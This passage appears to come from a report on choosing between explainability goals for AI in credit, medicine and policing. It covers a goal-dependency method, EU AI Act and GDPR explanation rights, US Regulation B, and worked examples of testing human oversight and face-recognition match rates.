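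This check works only if the sample was not chosen to mislead. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes that measures such as demographic parity depend on the data the auditor receives. It describes earlier work in which selected samples looked fair while staying close to the original data, so checking that a sample looks typical is not enough. The auditor should draw the sample from the full register of applications, and check that the register is complete by comparing it with an independent source, such as applicants' own records.

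**Using inherently interpretable models.** As Rudin argues, a readable model is its own explanation, so its readers don't need a separate account that could be false. But even with a readable loan formula, the lender could still choose which of three true reasons to put in the letter, so this defence works only if the lender publishes the formula or gives it to a regulator. Publishing it makes gaming easier. The defence also assumes that the published formula is the one in use, which applicants can check by calculating their own scores and comparing them with the decisions they received.

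## Choosing between the goals in credit, medicine and policing

Publishing a loan formula lets refused applicants check their scores, but also shows them which entries to falsify. A short refusal letter is easier to read but leaves out reasons, and testing for ethnic bias requires data that many applicants would rather not give. Because these goals conflict, a design team has to decide which matters most for its system and state it as a testable requirement.

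### From a list of goals to a test

Zhang and colleagues, from Saarland University and the University of Cologne, propose a method for choosing between the goals. It starts with their classification of goals by what would have to change to meet them, then adds two questions about each goal. The first is whether people want it in order to gain knowledge, guide action, prevent harm, help users understand, or justify a decision. The second is whether its legitimacy comes from a measurement, its usefulness for something else, an ethical commitment, or a higher rule, such as a law, that decides between such commitments.

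The last question matters most when goals conflict. A lender can write longer letters to make them more accurate, because brevity is only a means to an end. But to justify accepting less fairness for a more accurate model, it needs an ethical argument, which can't come from a benchmark.

The method then has three steps:

1. **Map the dependencies.** The team picks a few end goals and works backwards. It draws an arrow from one goal to another if the first has to be met before it makes sense to pursue the second.
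2. **Check feasibility.** For each goal, the team asks whether it has a clear definition, a formal version, an algorithm that achieves it and a measure of success. Some goals are ready to implement, some need a new mechanism, and some are out of reach until the goals they depend on are met.
3. **Define tasks.** The team turns the missing mechanisms into work for particular disciplines.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to an organisation whose staff oversee an AI system and have to reject harmful inputs and correct errors. The end goals are performance and responsibility. An overseer can be responsible only if they know enough about the situation, can change the outcome, control their own actions and have intentions that suit the role. They therefore need explanations that they can understand, that fit the situation and that suggest something they can do. The method that produces these explanations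 must be faithful, stable and fast enough to use at work.

According to the feasibility check, researchers can already measure faithfulness and stability. "Chronology" (preferring recent causes) and "distinction" (separating relevant factors from irrelevant ones) have formal definitions, but few explanation methods achieve either. Nobody has defined precisely what makes an explanation effective or understandable. Methods can also conflict, because most of these goals rely on feature attributions, while explanations in terms of human concepts are better at suggesting actions. The case ends with six tasks, such as developing explanations that preserve the order of causes and running psychological studies of what makes an explanation effective.

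These are research programmes more than tests, because none has a measure and a pass mark. A lender would need both. For example, it might give its officers 200 old loans that the model approved, of which 40 defaulted. To pass, officers who see the explanations would have to reject at least 20 of the 40 bad loans and at most 8 of the 160 good ones. They would then be right about at least 172 loans (86%), compared with 160 (80%) for the model alone. They would also have to beat officers who see only the model's decision and probability. The test covers only mistaken approvals, because the lender never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid.

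If the officers fail, the lender can use the map of dependencies to find out why. It can check first whether the explanations were faithful, then whether the officers understood them, and then whether they had the time and authority to overrule the model. Without this order, the lender might keep rewriting the explanations when the real problem was that officers had two minutes per file.

Some of the arrows are doubtful. According to the general instructions, goals for explanations usually presuppose goals for the system, but both worked cases put the explanation goals first. In the oversight case, the robustness of the AI system ultimately depends on the robustness of its explanations. This can't be true of the system itself, because the loan formula gives the same scores whether or not anyone explains them. It makes more sense as a claim about what people can find out about the system,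 and Zhang and colleagues treat such properties this way in their second case, on auditing. A team that confused the system's robustness with what people can find out about it could spend its budget on making the explanations more robust when the model itself is not.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifications and arrows rest on expert judgement, that other experts could draw different maps, and that nobody has tested the method on a large scale. A more basic limit is that a dependency map shows which goals have to come first, but not which matter more. For example, giving applicants useful advice and preventing gaming are both legitimate goals, and neither is a step towards the other, so the map can't show how much of one to give up for the other.

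### What the EU AI Act requires

The law settles some of these choices. The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in an annex, such as credit assessment and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it, but a lender that builds and uses its own model is both.

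Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that include the system's accuracy, what could reduce it and any foreseeable risks. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate" and the system's ability to explain its outputs "where applicable". The article doesn't prescribe an explanation method or entitle the refused applicant to anything.

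Article 14, also in the European Commission's text, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling this awareness. But awareness is a weak requirement, because a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still repeat the AI's wrong diagnosis.

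Article 86, again in the European Commission's version, gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the annex, but not AI that falls under the Act only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor used a diagnostic device therefore has no right to an explanation under this article, unless the device also has a listed use.

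In July 2026, the European Union postponed much of this. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Credit assessment and law enforcement fall under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one, according to National Law Review (2026). The delay was partly due to late technical standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Act exempts systems on the market before these duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

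Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems don't apply to the listed uses until December 2027. Because of this delay and the exemption for existing systems, an applicant whom a lender refuses in December 2026 may find it hard to rely on Article 86.

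One of the July changes helps with fairness. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They can do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A lender that doesn't record ethnicity could use this article to compare its Shapley values between ethnic groups. However, the article doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

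### The GDPR and the US duty to give reasons

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. It said a complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

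Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law can't automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake. For the loan model, the ruling supports sending the applicant a counterfactual and letting the regulator see the formula.

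AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may add little in practice because the GDPR already offers an equivalent right. This underrates the difference in scope between the two rights. The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made entirely by automated means, though the court has extended it to credit scores on which a lender relies heavily. Article 86 also covers decisions a loan officer makes after considering the model's output. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful about Article 86, and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under it must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

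US lenders have a more specific duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, or leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment would puzzle the applicant. But the official interpretation doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against someone, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The refused applicant in the loan example could therefore receive a letter that complies with the law and still not know whether to stay or move.

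| Rule | What it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Knowledge of the system's accuracy and limits | Reasons for the person affected |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Appropriate reliance | How many errors overseers must catch |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Understanding and contesting a decision | How to test whether the explanation is faithful |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | An intelligible account of how the company used the data | Whether the model treats groups equally |
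| US Regulation B | Faithful main reasons | How to improve, and how sure the model was |

None of these provisions covers what a lender should do about applicants who use its reasons to game its decisions. They also contain few numbers. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, who found the AI Act so abstract that it is hard to derive specific explainability metrics from it. The design team therefore has to set the pass marks, and what they should measure differs between sectors.

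### Who needs which explanation

| Recipient | Credit | Medicine | Policing and borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The main reasons and a change that would bring approval | How the AI's output affected their care | The grounds for the decision, if necessary without the details of the detection rules |
| Person deciding | Reasons and a calibrated probability | Findings they can check against the patient or scan | Reasons to doubt the match, and how often such matches are wrong |
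| Outside checker | A regulator sees the formula and the results by group | Safety assessors see the evidence on the hospital's own kind of patient | A court sees the rules, the logs and what the officer knew |

### Credit: faithful reasons first

A lender should put faithful reasons and fairness first. Applicants have a legal right to the reasons, and they can't correct a wrong date or challenge a bad rule if the lender leaves it out of the letter. This limits the defences against gaming, because the lender can't omit how long an applicant has lived at their address when that was a principal reason for the decision.

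The lender can still limit how much each letter reveals. One counterfactual and a ranked list of reasons tell the applicant what to do without revealing all the weights, and the lender can give the regulator the full formula. If the ranking and the counterfactual point to different features, the letter should explain why. In the loan example, time at the address lowered the applicant's score the most relative to the average applicant, but reducing debt by a third might be easier.

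The lender can test the letters by making the suggested change in each file and running the model again. Every file should pass, because the lender has both the model and the data. The test also catches mistakes such as forgetting that a raise lowers the ratio of debt to income.

A slower test would check whether the advice leads to improvement or gaming. The lender follows people who changed their entries after a refusal and then got a loan, and compares them with borrowers who were approved on their first application with the same score. If 80% of the first-application group repay but only 70% of the reapplicants do, the score overstates how likely reapplicants are to repay. With about 300 borrowers in each group, the lender would detect a gap of that size about four times in five. A gap wouldn't prove dishonesty, since reapplicants may differ in other ways, but it would show the lender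 which entries to check.

### Medicine: catching errors before they harm a patient

A hospital has less reason to worry that patients will game its model. Its first concerns are whether the model works for its own patients and whether clinicians notice when it is wrong. Faithful explanations matter mainly because they help with both.

Clinicians' needs also vary within medicine. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, say that wearable heart monitors need calibrated outputs and few false alarms, to avoid unnecessary treatment. If each device gave a false alarm on just 1% of days, 100,000 wearers would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, and explaining each one well would not make up for that. In newborn care, where data are scarce and the stakes high, they list what-if analysis and testing across institutions among the methods used. They also cite a study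 by Fehr and colleagues that found significant gaps in the documentation of certified medical AI products in Europe, so a hospital can't assume that a certified product comes with the information it needs.

Safety engineers would organise the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the pneumonia model, the main claim might be that patients it rates as low-risk can safely go home. That claim depends on narrower ones: that the training data fit this use, that the patterns the model learned make medical sense, that clinicians catch its errors, and that someone will notice if its performance declines.

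Explanations are most valuable here when they disprove one of the claims. The asthma graph alone disproved the claim about medical sense, but a set of graphs with nothing odd in them would be much weaker evidence for it.

In *Artificial Intelligence Explainability* (2021), McDermid, Jia and colleagues match explanation methods to the purposes of different groups, including safety engineers and regulators. They stress that explanations of a model have to be linked to explanations of the human decisions behind it. In the pneumonia case, for example, the graph shows that the model treats asthma as protective, but not that its developers trained it on patients' outcomes under the care they received, which for those with asthma was usually intensive care. A safety case should record that choice and the reasons for it, so that an assessor can see that the model does not predict what the hospital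 needs to know.

A trial that ran the model silently while doctors treated everyone as usual would miss the asthma problem, because doctors would still send asthma patients to intensive care. A hospital could begin by sending home only patients whom both the model and a doctor consider low-risk. If none of the first 300 died, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the death rate in this group was below 1%. The trial would not measure the risk for patients on whom the doctor and the model disagree.

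The hospital could test the explanations by randomly assigning clinicians to see the model's output with or without an explanation, then counting the errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, a clinician who reviews 100 ordinary files will see only about five errors. The testers would have to add more cases that the model gets wrong, though clinicians who see many errors in a test may become more suspicious than they are at work.

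The law supports some of this, but the duties on human oversight don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the July changes, the Commission can also limit some AI Act duties where product law gives equal or better protection. A hospital that buys a system before August 2028 should write its tests into the contract.

### Policing and borders: secrecy that a court can examine

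Police and border agencies have the best case for secrecy. A smuggler who learns why officers stopped one car can change the next one, and honest travellers gain little from advice on how to avoid a search. But someone can lose their liberty because of a mistake, and the people affected often can't choose another agency as they might choose another bank. The first goals are therefore to make few wrongful matches, treat groups equally and keep a record that a court can examine. Giving a detailed explanation at the roadside or the border is a lower priority.

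The EU Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2022, in case C-817/19, on the screening of airline passengers' records. Authorities don't have to reveal their screening criteria to a passenger during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand the system well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs applied them, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk. The court also rejected self-learning AI for setting these criteria, partly because its opacity could make it impossible to find out why it had flagged someone. This is a stronger argument for readable models than any in the credit rules, and it holds even where agencies value secrecy, because they can keep a readable rule confidential and still explain it to a judge.

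A police officer using face recognition needs to know how often its matches are wrong. Suppose a camera system checks a million travellers, 100 of whom are wanted. It flags 90 of those 100 and, by mistake, 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 1,000 people, so only about 8% of its matches are right. An explanation that highlights the similar features of two faces could easily make an officer forget that most matches are wrong. Showing where the faces differ would be more useful.

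For systems that identify people at a distance, Article 14 adds a check by two people, who must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer confirms 95% of the true matches and 10% of the false ones:

| Stage | Wanted people | Wrongly matched people |
|---|---|---|
| After the system | 90 | 1,000 |
| After one reviewer | about 86 | 100 |
| After two reviewers | about 81 | 10 |

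The second reviewer spares 90 innocent people but misses about four more wanted ones. These figures assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If the second can see the first's decision, or the faces are so alike that both reviewers are fooled, many more false matches will get through.

The Act lets EU or national law drop this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest, so an agency that uses the exception should at least have to show, with figures like these, what the second reviewer would have cost and prevented.

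An agency can measure the real figures by secretly adding known false matches to its officers' queue and counting how many the officers confirm, with separate results for each ethnic group. To test its records, it could give an independent expert the stored files from past cases and ask them to reproduce each match and establish what the officer saw before acting. If the expert can't reconstruct a case, a court would have to rely on the agency's own account of it.
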